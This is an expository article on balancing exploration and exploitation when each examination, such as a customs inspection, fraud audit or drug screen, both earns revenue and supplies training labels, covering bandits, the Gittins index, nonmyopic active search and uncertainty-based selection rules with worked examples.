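# Exploration and exploitation when every query also earns revenue

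## Queries that pay and teach

A customs office receives a declaration for every import but can open only a small part of the goods. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, put the usual inspection rate at roughly 1 to 5 per cent. Some kinds of check are far rarer. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, an article on a European Commission report, gives 387,588 product-compliance checks on nearly six billion items entering the European Union in 2025. That is 65 per million, down from 203 per million in 2022. (These checks look for unsafe or non-compliant products, not for unpaid duty.)

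When a customs officer opens a consignment and finds that the importer has misdeclared it, the office can collect extra duty. Every inspection also produces a record of whether goods of that type, from that importer and at that declared price, were fraudulent. If the office uses a statistical model to choose inspections, that record becomes training data for the model's next version. The goods that bring in the most duty are often not the ones that improve the model most. A shipment that closely resembles fifty past frauds will probably bring in extra duty but hardly change the model. Inspecting a product that no officer has ever opened may bring in nothing, but the result could change how the model scores every later shipment of it.

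Tax agencies choosing returns to audit are in the same position, as are insurers choosing claims to investigate and employers choosing applicants to hire. A *query* is the examination of one case. It uses up part of a *budget*, the number of cases the organisation can examine in a period or in total, and reveals the case's *label*, the true outcome, such as fraudulent or not. It may also earn something at once. The *yield* is what the examined cases earn, counted either in positives found or in money. The two counts can rank cases differently. A one-in-five chance of recovering $50 ranks above a one-in-twenty chance of recovering $1,000 if the office counts positives, but below it if the office counts money.

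### The selection cycle

Kim and colleagues write the process as a loop, which in their version runs once a week.

1. A new batch of declarations arrives. Each one lists features such as the importer, the commodity code and the declared price. None has a label yet.
2. The office sets its budget as a share of the batch. With 5,000 declarations and a rate of 2 per cent, officers can make 100 inspections.
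3. A model trained on all the labels gathered so far scores every declaration. The model that Kim and colleagues use produces two scores, one for the probability of fraud and one for the revenue that an inspection would raise.
4. A selection rule turns the scores into a list of 100 items, and officers inspect them.
5. Each inspection returns a label and perhaps some duty. The office adds the new labels to the training data and retrains the model before the next batch.

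China Customs runs a cycle of this kind on a national scale. A World Customs Organization (2026) case study describes TianXuan, a set of programs in use at 260 ports since November 2023. TianXuan scores declarations in real time and issues inspection instructions, while a neural network continually relates the inspection results to the risk factors in the declarations. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, describes a looser arrangement in Lithuania, where a system called DIRVA ranks trucks and railway wagons by risk from about 1,000 X-ray images a day. An analyst decides which vehicles officers should search, and the search results go back into the system, where they can support further training.

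The goal, as Kim and colleagues define it, is the selection rule with the largest yield summed over all periods. If Sₜ is the set of items inspected in week t and m(Sₜ) is what that set earns, then

total yield = m(S₁) + m(S₂) + m(S₃) + …

Learning affects this sum only by changing later selections. Each week's inspections are added to the training data, so Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ∪ Sₜ, where Xₜ is the training data at the start of week t. The model that chooses S₂ has therefore trained on S₁, and the choice in week 1 affects m(S₁) directly and can affect every later term through the model. An office that maximises each week's term separately ignores this effect and can end up with a smaller total. A label that never changes a later selection adds only the duty collected on the day of the inspection.

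The loop also assumes that what officers open in week 1 does not affect the declarations of week 2. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) treats problems in which actions change the next situation as a separate class, because they require planning as well as estimation. This assumption does not always hold in customs, since some importers may work out what the model looks for and adapt. Kim and colleagues partly allow for this by having the exploration part of their method pick items at random when their model's recent results are poor.

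### Exploitation, exploration and regret

A hypothetical port illustrates the remaining terms. Its officers can inspect 100 consignments a week, divided between footwear and solar panels. More than 100 consignments of each arrive every week, and every fraud they find brings in the same duty. The officers have opened 400 consignments of footwear and found 80 fraudulent. Solar panels are new to the port, and the officers have opened four consignments and found no fraud.

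A *posterior* is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible true rates, given the data so far. Suppose the office first treated every fraud rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Its posterior for footwear is now centred close to 20 per cent, give or take about two points. For panels the posterior average is about 17 per cent, but the spread is wide enough to leave roughly a one-in-three chance that the true rate is above 20 per cent.

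Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, set out the same updating for insurance claims with many features. In their model the chance of fraud depends on a claim's features x through unknown weights θ. After an investigation with outcome y, the posterior π changes as follows:

πᵢ₊₁(θ) = πᵢ(θ) × p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x)

Each candidate θ gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the outcome, and the denominator rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Revelas and colleagues prove that this formula stays correct even though the insurer chooses the claims, as long as it bases the choice only on past data. The choice still affects which claims supply outcomes, and therefore which parts of θ the insurer can estimate well.

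*Exploitation* means choosing the cases that the current model predicts will bring in the most revenue. At the port, this means using all 100 inspections on footwear, which finds about 20 frauds a week.

*Greedy selection* exploits every week and never deliberately explores, although the office still retrains on the results. Revelas and colleagues call it the most-likely strategy and say it is common practice among insurers. A port that selects this way keeps learning, but only about footwear. Its officers would open a fifth consignment of panels only if the footwear estimate fell below 17 per cent.

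*Exploration* means choosing a case partly or wholly to learn from its label. The port might move five of its 100 inspections to panels, an *exploration share* of 5 per cent. On current estimates, the expected loss is about a sixth of one detected fraud. If two of the five panel consignments turn out to be fraudulent, the posterior average for panels rises to about 27 per cent. This is higher than the average for footwear, so plain exploitation would choose panels the following week.

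*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) splits the budget in the same way, giving some of the day's queries to exploration and the rest to the transactions with the highest risk scores. Kim and colleagues report that many customs offices already reserve a small random sample for learning new fraud patterns. In their own simulations on trade records from three African countries, a mix of exploration and exploitation did better than exploitation alone.

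*Regret* is the yield lost compared with always making the best choice in hindsight of the true rates. Suppose that the true fraud rate is 20 per cent for footwear and 35 per cent for panels. A week spent entirely on footwear finds 20 frauds on average where panels would have produced 35, so the regret for that week is 15. With five inspections on panels it falls to 14.25. In general, for N inspections and a best true rate μ*,

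regret = N × μ* − expected number of positives found.

Seldin states the measure in terms of losses instead of gains, which only reverses the signs. A real office cannot calculate its own regret because it does not know the true rates. Researchers use the measure in proofs and simulations, where they know the true rates.

Three more terms describe what the office can and cannot see. Under *one-sided feedback*, labels exist only for selected cases, so a lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. *Drift* is change over time in the cases or in what makes a case positive, as when importers move to suppliers in another country. A *population estimate* is an estimate of the average outcome over all cases, examined or not. Inspection results do not supply one directly. In the European figures that Il Sole 24 Ore reports, customs suspended the goods in 205,888 of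 the 387,588 checks in 2025, or 53 per cent. That rate describes only the items that officers checked and is not an estimate for the six billion that entered.

### How the problem differs from its neighbours

*Active learning* is the study of which cases to label so that a model improves with few labels. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) explains that it is useful because unlabelled data may be abundant while labels are slow or expensive to get, and an algorithm that chooses its own training data can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels. Ordinarily, labels cost money and bring in none. For example, a project that pays someone to sort photographs into cats and dogs earns nothing extra when a photograph shows a cat. Researchers therefore judge the method by the model's accuracy on a test set.

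Kim and colleagues argue that neither a fixed test set nor a separate labelling budget suits customs. A fixed test set cannot be used to detect drift, and an officer who opens one box to improve the model leaves another shut. An office that inspects 2 per cent of cases also should not aim for accuracy over all of them. The model can rank thousands of harmless consignments in the wrong order without losing any duty, provided that the hundred most worth inspecting are at the top.

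Active search is a closer match. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett et al., 2012) defines it as finding members of one valuable class as quickly as possible, and contrasts this with most earlier work, which sought labels that would make a model more accurate. Finding a positive is itself the reward, as it is in customs. Most work on active search gives every find the same value, but *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives less value to further finds of the same class. An agency that would rather uncover ten different schemes than the same scheme ten times could measure its yield that way. The main difference from the customs cycle is that active search usually works through one pool of cases, whereas the customs office faces a new batch every week.

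The invented port, with its two kinds of goods and one fixed fraud rate for each, is a small *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser learns only by choosing them. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Real declarations do not fit this model well, because a gambler can pull the same arm repeatedly, while each consignment arrives only once and inspectors would learn nothing more by opening it again.

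Revelas and colleagues describe two ways around this. An insurer can sort claims into groups and treat each group as an arm with a constant fraud rate, but broad groups mix honest and dishonest claimants, and narrow groups leave too few investigations in each. The other way is a *contextual bandit*, which uses one model for all cases and features of each case to help predict its payoff. A fraudulent shipment of panels can then raise the predicted risk of the same importer's other goods and of other importers' panels. The office learns faster this way if the model has roughly the right form, but otherwise it draws the wrong conclusions about goods it has never opened.

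The contextual bandit is the closest standard model, though its textbook form usually handles one case at a time. For example, a doctor reads a patient's medical record, picks a treatment, and sees only that treatment's outcome. A customs office has two actions for each consignment, opening it or letting it through, but all of a week's decisions share one budget.

In all of these bandit problems, the chooser has to take an option to learn about it. Other decisions don't require this. A government can run one policy while it studies another, and an investor can research companies outside the portfolio. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) models such cases with two projects, each either good or bad. At every moment the agent has one unit of investment, which earns money, and one unit of attention, which can bring conclusive news about a project's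 quality. When the two are wholly separate, the agent should always invest in whichever project currently looks better, because doing so gives up no information. The agent's only hard decision is then where to direct attention.

Lizzeri and colleagues then require a fraction α of the attention to go to the project that is currently earning. At α = 1 the model becomes the slot machine, and the agent may settle permanently on the worse project. At any value below 1, an agent who plans optimally ends up with the better project in the long run, because news about the alternative keeps arriving without any loss of income. Being able to earn from one project while learning about the other is worth most when the agent is moderately patient, news comes at a moderate pace and neither project looks close to certain.

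Customs inspection belongs at the slot-machine end. The shared model makes this slightly less true, because inspecting footwear can reveal something about an importer who also ships panels. But setting aside a share of inspections for exploration does not separate learning from earning, because the port's five panel inspections come out of the same hundred that could have gone to footwear. To separate them, the office would need labels from outside that budget, such as from extra inspections that another agency paid for.

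## What a learning query is worth, and how the remaining budget changes it

Whether the port should move five inspections from footwear to solar panels depends on how much the five labels will improve later choices of what to inspect. The *value of a label* is the expected gain in later yield from the choices it may change. It has the same units as yield, so an office can compare it with the finds it gives up by inspecting a less promising case.

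Suppose that k inspections will remain after the present one. Write V(k, D) for the most that the office can expect those k inspections to earn if its data so far are D. For a case x,

value of x's label = E[V(k, D + x's label)] − V(k, D)

where E averages over the labels that x may turn out to have, weighted by their current probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the value is never negative, because the office can always carry on as if it had not seen the label. The value is zero if k is zero, since the office then has nothing left to choose. It is also zero if the office would make the same later choices whatever the label turned out to be.

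A label can therefore improve a model and still be worth nothing. If the office only opens goods with an estimated fraud rate above 20 per cent, lowering the estimate for cut flowers from 3 per cent to 1 does not change what it opens. Bayesian experimental design usually ranks experiments by expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty about some quantity, and that ranking can favour inspecting the cut flowers. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting only information about quantities that could change what the chooser does, and weighing it against the regret expected from the query.

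### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose an office knows one group of goods well and finds 0.30 frauds per inspection there. A new group has a rate of 0.50 with probability 0.3 and a rate of 0.10 with probability 0.7. Its expected rate is 0.22, so greedy selection never inspects it.

The office considers 20 trial inspections of the new group. On average they would find 4.4 frauds, 1.6 fewer than the same number of inspections in the known group. We assume the trial settles whether the new group is good or poor. With probability 0.7 it is poor, and the office returns to the known group, having gained nothing from the labels. With probability 0.3 it is good, and the office moves there and finds an average of 0.20 more frauds per later inspection. The average gain is therefore 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 frauds per later inspection. Since 1.6 / 0.06 is 26.7, the trial is worthwhile if about 27 or more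 inspections follow it.

Twenty inspections are not quite decisive. The office should move if it finds six or more frauds, but a good group yields fewer than six about 2 per cent of the time, and a poor group yields six or more about 1 per cent of the time. Allowing for these errors lowers the gain to 0.057 and raises the break-even point to 28. Shorter trials cost less but lead to the wrong choice more often. The table assumes that after the trial the office picks the group that looks better and stays with it.

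| Trial inspections | Cost in finds | Gain per later inspection | Later inspections needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.037 | 11 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 0.057 | 28 |

A larger budget makes exploration worthwhile and also justifies more of it. With 50 inspections in total, a trial of five inspections gains about 1.3 finds overall, and a trial of 20 gains only 0.1. With 500 in total, the trial of five gains about 18 finds and the trial of 20 gains about 26.

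Labels can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If the known group's rate is raised to 0.40, one fraud in the new group lifts its estimated rate from 0.22 to 0.37, which is still too low for the office to switch groups. Two frauds in a row lift it to 0.47, which is enough. If the office values the first label as though it would learn nothing afterwards, it gives that label a value of zero and never tries the new group. Yet a trial of 20 would be worthwhile if somewhat more than 120 inspections followed. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) describes the *knowledge gradient* as a rule that chooses each measurement by its one-step value, so it has this flaw.

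### The optimal recursion

An office that reconsiders after every result does better than one that commits to a trial of fixed length. If it counts its yield in positives found, its best rule satisfies

V(k, D) = max over x of { p(x | D) + E[V(k − 1, D + x's label)] }, with V(0, D) = 0

where k now includes the present inspection and p(x | D) is the current probability that x is positive. The first term is what the inspection earns at once. The second is everything that the remaining inspections can earn, including whatever the new label adds to them.

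The office solves the equation backwards. With one inspection left, the second term is zero, so exploring has no benefit and the office should inspect the case most likely to be positive. With two left, it considers every case and both possible labels, works out the best final inspection for each, and averages over the labels. It then uses the results for two inspections to calculate those for three, and so on.

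In the example with rates of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, this calculation is short enough to do by hand, because only the counts of fraudulent and clean consignments in the new group matter. With five or fewer inspections left, the office should stay with the known group. With six or more, it should open one consignment from the new group. If it has exactly six and the first is clean, it should return to the known group for the other five. If the first is fraudulent, it should continue with the new group, and return if the next three are all clean. The fixed trial of 20 needed 48 inspections in total to break even. Exploration becomes worthwhile with far fewer inspections here because the office can abandon the new group after one clean consignment.

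The best choice for the same data therefore depends on k. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which studies robots that search rooms for objects, makes this point about machine-learned rules. If a rule's inputs omit the remaining budget, it has to treat situations that differ only in budget the same way, even when they need different actions.

The recursion is far too slow for most real pools. Each step of lookahead multiplies the work by the number of candidates and by the two possible labels, so looking ℓ steps ahead among n candidates takes on the order of (2n)^ℓ calculations. For 100,000 candidates and three steps, that is about 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations.

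### The Gittins index

For one class of problems, the recursion splits into a separate, much smaller calculation for each option. Each calculation gives the option's *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins, which measures how good a sure alternative would have to be before the chooser preferred it to that uncertain option.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, introduce the index with a search among boxes. Opening a box costs 1, and at the end the searcher keeps the contents of one open box. One box is already open and holds 10. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2, box B holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the searcher could open only one more box, A would be better, because after the opening cost it improves on the 10 by ½ × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1 on average, and B by only 0.6. If the searcher can open the second box after finding the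 first empty, B is the better one to start with, worth 11.4 on average against 11.3 for A.

The index of a closed box is the amount g in hand at which opening it would break even on average, and it is calculated without reference to the other box. For A, ½ × (14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12. For B, ⅕ × (18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. The searcher should open the closed box with the highest index as long as that index exceeds the best amount in hand, so B comes first.

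For repeated inspections the sure alternative is a group with a known rate. The index of an uncertain group is the known rate at which the office would be indifferent between trying the uncertain group, with the right to come back, and staying with the known one for good. This requires a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which each find loses value for every step that it lies in the future. The index has a simple formula for a large group whose items all share one label, fraudulent with probability p, since a single inspection then settles the matter:

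g = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If p is 0.1 and the office cares only about the present (γ = 0), the index equals p, or 0.10. It rises to 0.18 at γ = 0.5 and 0.53 at γ = 0.9. An office with γ = 0.9 should therefore try a group that has a 90% chance of being entirely honest before it returns to one where half of all consignments are fraudulent.

Scully and Terenin prove that, under several conditions, a rule is optimal if and only if it always takes an option with the highest index. Screening usually doesn't meet these conditions.

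- The options are independent. In customs, a fraud by one importer changes the estimates for everything else that importer ships.
- An option stays as it was while nobody chooses it. Drift changes the fraud rates of goods that no officer is opening.
- The chooser takes one option at a time and learns from it before choosing again. A port picks 100 consignments from one list.
- Rewards lose value at a constant rate, or the process ends by itself when an option is finished, as when the searcher keeps a box. With a fixed annual budget, the last inspection in December counts in full and the one after it does not exist.
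- New options do not turn up in an arbitrary way. Extensions of the theorem allow steady random arrivals, but trade has seasons and sudden changes of route.

When the theorem doesn't hold, the index can still work well as an approximation. Greece used a version of it in its 2020 border-testing programme. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are more common substitutes because they are easier to compute.

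Guha studies a different kind of budget, in which the chooser first runs a fixed number of trials, whose revenue doesn't count, and then commits to one option. A tax agency that pilots several audit programmes before adopting one is in roughly this position. The Gittins index is not optimal here, and exact dynamic programming takes exponential time in general. Guha gives a fast method that achieves at least 43 per cent of the best possible expected value, and another whose guarantee approaches 63 per cent when the trial budget is large enough relative to the problem.

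The same paper shows how much regret can come from the budget rather than the rule. Suppose there are 200 options, each good with probability 1/200, and one trial reveals whether an option is good. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one option is good, but with 100 trials, even the best rule finds a good one only 40 per cent of the time. The 23-point gap counts as regret when measured against perfect knowledge, although no rule could have avoided it.

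### Active search

In active search, the items are correlated, which the Gittins theorem does not allow. The chooser can make T queries from a fixed pool and can query each item only once, so all the value of a label comes from what it implies about other items. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) describes the items as bandit arms correlated with their neighbours.

Finding positives can take far fewer labels than learning to classify the pool. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses "active search" for the narrower task of finding a single positive. It gives cases where one label is enough for that search, while the number needed for an accurate classifier grows with the complexity of the problem.

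Suppose that a pool contains several unrelated items, each positive with probability 0.5, and a cluster of items that share one unknown label, positive with probability 0.4. The cluster might be a set of consignments that all rely on the same certificate of origin. With one query, an unrelated item is better, at 0.5 against 0.4. With two, the chooser can compare these plans:

- Two unrelated items give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected finds.
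- Starting with the cluster gives two finds with probability 0.4, because the next item in the cluster is then certain. Otherwise the chooser turns to an unrelated item at 0.5. The total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

Querying the cluster first reduces the expected finds from that query by 0.1. Its label adds 0.2 expected finds later, because with probability 0.4 it allows a query with a 0.5 chance of success to be replaced by one that is certain to succeed.

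When more queries remain, a cluster is worth trying at a much lower probability. With T queries left and at least T items of each kind, the cluster should come first whenever its probability exceeds 1 / (T + 1). That threshold is a third for two queries, about 9 per cent for ten and about 1 per cent for 100.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* builds on a three-item version of this example to prove that the advantage of a longer lookahead can be unbounded. For any two lookahead lengths and any number N, there is a pool on which the longer lookahead finds more than N times as many positives as the shorter one.

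Comparing one-step with two-step lookahead shows how the proof works. Suppose a chooser has 1,000 queries and a pool of 1,000 unrelated items, each positive with probability 1 per cent, plus 1,000 clusters of 1,000 items each, where a whole cluster is positive with probability 0.9 per cent. Greedy selection always queries the unrelated items, because 1 per cent is higher than 0.9 per cent, and finds ten positives on average. Two-step lookahead starts with a cluster, because one positive there guarantees another. Two queries that start in a cluster yield about 0.028 positives on average, against 0.020 for two unrelated items. The chooser then tries one cluster after another until it hits a positive one, which takes about 111 attempts on average, and uses all its remaining queries there, for an expected total of about 890 positives.

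To show that a lookahead of ℓ steps can fail, the proof replaces the unrelated items with small clusters of ℓ items. A calculation that stops after ℓ steps counts at most ℓ items, so a cluster of ℓ and a cluster of thousands count as equally large, and the policy picks whichever is slightly more likely. Smaller probabilities and a larger budget then make the ratio arbitrarily large.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, prove more broadly that no polynomial-time rule (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal expected finds. In their construction, a small secret set of items encodes the location of a large group of positives. A chooser with unlimited computing time can work out which labels to read, but a polynomial-time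 rule almost never finds any information about the secret set, and without it has almost no chance of finding the large group.

Both theorems concern specially constructed worst cases, and the gains on real data are much smaller. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* reports a search for papers from one machine-learning conference among 38,079 papers linked by citations. With 500 queries, greedy selection found 167 on average, two-step lookahead 180 and three-step lookahead 187. Random choice would have found about 29. Three-step lookahead was only feasible because the researchers could discard any candidate whose best possible total was below the total already expected from another. This cut the time to choose each query from an estimated 146 days to 15 seconds.

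### How efficient nonmyopic search scores a candidate

Jiang and colleagues avoid the heavy computation of deep lookahead with a simplification they call *efficient nonmyopic search*, or ENS. (A nonmyopic rule takes account of more than the next few steps.) ENS assumes that after the present query the chooser will pick all the remaining items at once, with no further learning. The best batch is then easy to find because it is made up of the items with the highest probabilities. With ℓ queries left, including the present one, ENS scores a candidate x as follows.

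1. Take the current probability p that x is positive.
2. Pretend that x has turned out positive, update the model, and add up the ℓ − 1 highest probabilities among the other unlabelled items. Call the sum S₁.
3. Pretend that x has turned out negative and do the same. Call the sum S₀.
4. Compute the score: p + p × S₁ + (1 − p) × S₀.

The chooser queries the item with the highest score, updates the model with the real label, reduces ℓ by one and starts again. In the example with two queries, the cluster scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 and an unrelated item scores 1.0, the same as in the full recursion. The score always matches the full recursion for the last two queries and approximates it before that. Exploration fades out as ℓ falls, and the user has no exploration parameter to set.

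The drawback of this simplification is that ENS credits a query only with what its own label would change. In the earlier example with a known group at 0.40, finding one fraud in the new group would not move any later inspection there. S₁ and S₀ both consist of items from the known group, so ENS never tries the new one, even with thousands of inspections left.

The scores also depend on the model's estimate of how its predictions would change with new labels. Jiang and colleagues warn that lookahead may hurt if the model is wrong. For example, a model that wrongly treats two kinds of goods as related will overestimate how much a label for one reveals about the other.

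### Results against greedy selection

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on pools whose labels they already had, revealing each label only when a rule selected that item. One pool held 118,678 alloys, of which about 4 per cent can form metallic glass. The others came from drug screening, where the task was to find the compounds that bind to a given protein among more than 100,000 candidates. For each of these, they tried two ways of describing molecules to the model. Every search began with one known positive.

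| Pool | Queries | Greedy | Two-step | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alloys | 100 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 94.5 |
| Alloys | 300 | 273 | 273 | 279 |
| Alloys | 500 | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Alloys | 700 | 633 | 632 | 645 |
| Alloys | 900 | 798 | 802 | 815 |
| Drugs, first description | 500 | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drugs, second description | 500 | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS found the most in every row, 2 to 4 per cent more than greedy selection for alloys and 5 to 8 per cent more for drugs. The alloys left little room for improvement, since about nine in ten greedy queries already succeeded.

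The drug experiments also tested a plan of learning first and exploiting afterwards. This plan trained the model on labels for a random 5 per cent of the pool, about 5,000 compounds, and then queried the 500 compounds most likely to be active. Those 500 queries found 189 and 134 actives under the two descriptions. Greedy selection found far more with a tenth of the labels, choosing compounds near actives it had already found.

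When Jiang and colleagues ran ENS on the alloys with a budget of 900 queries, it had found 89.0 positives after 100 queries and 270 after 300, slightly fewer than greedy selection at both points. It was ahead by query 500, but an office that judged it on the first few weeks could well drop it before then.

One source of the gain, leaving near-certain positives for later, may not carry over to customs. In a simulated pool of points on a square, with positives around the centre and in the corners, ENS made many of its first 100 queries at the edge of the central group and in some of the corners. It left many near-certain positives in the centre for the second half, and ended with about 40 more positives than two-step lookahead. A customs office cannot leave a suspicious container until December, because the container will have left the port by then. It can postpone inspections only for kinds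 of goods that keep arriving.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

ENS is still slow on very large pools. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett, 2024) describes a small neural network trained to imitate ENS. The network takes four numbers for each candidate: its probability of being positive, the remaining budget, the summed probabilities of its nearest unlabelled neighbours, and how similar those neighbours are to the candidate. The number of neighbours equals the number of queries that would remain.

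The researchers trained the network on small artificial pools, where ENS takes little compute. The network searched a pool, ENS computed the choice it would have made at each point, and the researchers added these choices to the training data before the next round. They then gave the network and the competing methods 100 queries on six real tasks.

| Task | Greedy | ENS | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
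| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Clothing images | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Metallic glasses | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Drug screening, about 100,000 compounds | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Molecule design, 1.5 million | 11.2 | too slow | 15.5 |
| Drug screening, 6.7 million | 36.9 | too slow | 39.8 |

The gain for clothing images is much larger than any gain in the 2018 tests. The positives among the clothing images belonged to three separate classes, and each search began with one positive and one negative. Greedy selection tends to stay in the region where it made its first finds, so it does worst when positives lie in several distant groups. On the largest pool, the network took about 37 minutes per query, compared with an estimated ten hours for ENS. Waiting 37 minutes is acceptable for laboratory work but not for a port that scores declarations in real time.

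Nguyen and colleagues also tested less directed exploration. Making 10, 20 or 30 random queries before switching to greedy selection did somewhat better than pure greedy selection on disease hotspots, where positives are common, but worse on the other five tasks. An upper confidence bound, which here added a bonus for uncertainty about the item's own label, did not beat greedy selection on any of the six tasks.

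*Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns its selection rule during the search. It is designed for genetic screening, where a laboratory switches genes off or on, alone or in combination, to find those that produce a wanted effect. The method scores each candidate by its predicted probability of a hit plus a correction from a neural network, which trains on the results so far. A single screen supplies little training data, so the method also hides earlier results, refits the model without them, and measures how much the predictions change when they are restored. If a result changes no prediction for the remaining candidates, the method gives no weight to future hits in that step of the training.

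In a screen for genes that affect the immune signalling protein IL-2, Zhang and colleagues' method found 367 hits on average, against 254 for choosing by predicted probability alone. Very little of the difference came from looking ahead. The method still found 361 hits when the weight on future finds was fixed at zero, so that the network only corrected errors in the predicted probabilities. With full weight on future finds, as the true objective requires, the total fell to 320. Zhang and colleagues show that a larger weight brings the target closer to the true objective but makes errors in the estimated future value more harmful. They compared their method with ten others, but not with ENS.

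Other recent work changes the goal or the way of planning. Li and colleagues tested their mix of information and regret on a drug search that aimed to cover as many chemical families as possible. Their method found active compounds in an average of 9.75 previously unseen families, against 2.00 for greedy search. This result measures variety, so a rule that does well on it may not find the most positives. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026), which studies teams of search robots, replaces the tree of possible futures with a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating images. Here it proposes whole sequences of actions.

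None of these methods can gain much where knowing one case's label does little to help predict the next. Zhang and colleagues measured this in their eight genetic screens by comparing the hit rate among each hit's ten nearest neighbours with the overall hit rate. The ratio ranged from 0.83 to 6.27, and a ratio below 1 means that hits were rarer near other hits. The screens with stronger clustering tended to show larger gains over random choice. When the researchers rearranged the hits in a simulated pool so that their positions were nearly random, every method did about as well as random choice.

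## Which kind of uncertainty is worth paying for

Most selection rules are simpler than the lookahead methods. They score each case from the model's current estimates and differ mainly in which kind of uncertainty they count. Suppose a port sorts its consignments into four groups.

| Group | Estimated fraud rate | Standard deviation | Labels behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | about 95 |
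| B | 0.50 | 0.02 | about 624 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | about 5 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 35 |

The standard deviation shows how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate. The last column gives roughly how many labels would leave an error of that size.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the rate

The port knows the fraud rate for group B almost exactly, but an officer about to open a consignment from B still cannot tell whether it is fraudulent. Another hundred labels would not make the outcome easier to predict. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the uncertainty about a single case that would remain even if the port knew the rate exactly. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the rate itself, and labels reduce it.

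For a yes-or-no label with estimated rate m and standard deviation s, the two parts add up to the variance of the next outcome:

m(1 − m) = [m(1 − m) − s²] + s²

The bracketed term is the aleatoric part of the variance, and s² is the epistemic part. For B, the variance is 0.2496 + 0.0004, so labels could remove less than 0.2 per cent of it. For C, it is 0.1875 + 0.0400, so labels could remove about 18 per cent.

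*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) gives the same split in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit):

information from a label = entropy of the outcome now − expected entropy if the true rate were known

That comes to about 0.001 bits for a label in B and 0.14 bits for one in C. A fraud raises the estimated rate by s²/m, and a clean result lowers it by s²/(1 − m). One fraud would therefore raise B's estimate from 0.500 to 0.501. C's estimate of 0.35 would rise to 0.46 after one fraud or fall to 0.29 after one clean consignment.

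The distinction also matters for what an office should buy. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, recommends collecting more labels if epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more features of each case if aleatoric uncertainty dominates. For group B, an X-ray image of every container might separate the fraudulent half from the honest half, whereas more inspections would only confirm that the fraud rate is 50%.

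Labels for group D have the same problem as those for cut flowers. One fraud would raise D's estimate from 0.10 to 0.125, which would not change what the port opens.

### How the rules choose

Greedy selection takes the group with the highest m and ignores s. *Uncertainty sampling* takes the case whose outcome the model finds hardest to predict. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, write it as

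query the case with the smallest |p − (1 − p)|

where p is the predicted probability of fraud. The office scores every case, queries the one closest to 0.5, adds the label and retrains. Other versions choose the case with the lowest confidence in the predicted label, or the highest entropy, but with only two possible labels they all rank cases by closeness to 0.5. None of them uses an estimate of the model's error. A prediction of 0.5 based on 600 labels gets the same score as one based on six.

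*Epsilon-greedy selection* makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an option uniformly at random. It needs no error estimates either, so inaccurate ones cannot affect its selections. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a version in which ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of choices so far. With a suitable constant, its regret grows only logarithmically with t.

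An *upper confidence bound* adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty:

score = m + z × s

The office picks z, computes the score for each option, queries the highest and updates m and s. If the model doesn't supply s, the office can use a count instead. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses m + C × √(1/n), where n is the number of times the chooser has taken the option and C sets the size of the bonus. Because each consignment arrives only once, the office has to count by group. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) describes a card-fraud system that uses a regression tree to group transactions with similar expected rewards.

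The bonus helps only if s is about right. If the model is overconfident about goods it has never seen, their bonus is too small, and the rule skips the cases it should try.

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores by drawing random rates.

1. Keep a posterior for the rate of each group.
2. Draw one possible rate from each posterior.
3. Inspect a consignment from the group with the highest draw.
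4. Update that group's posterior with the label, and draw again.

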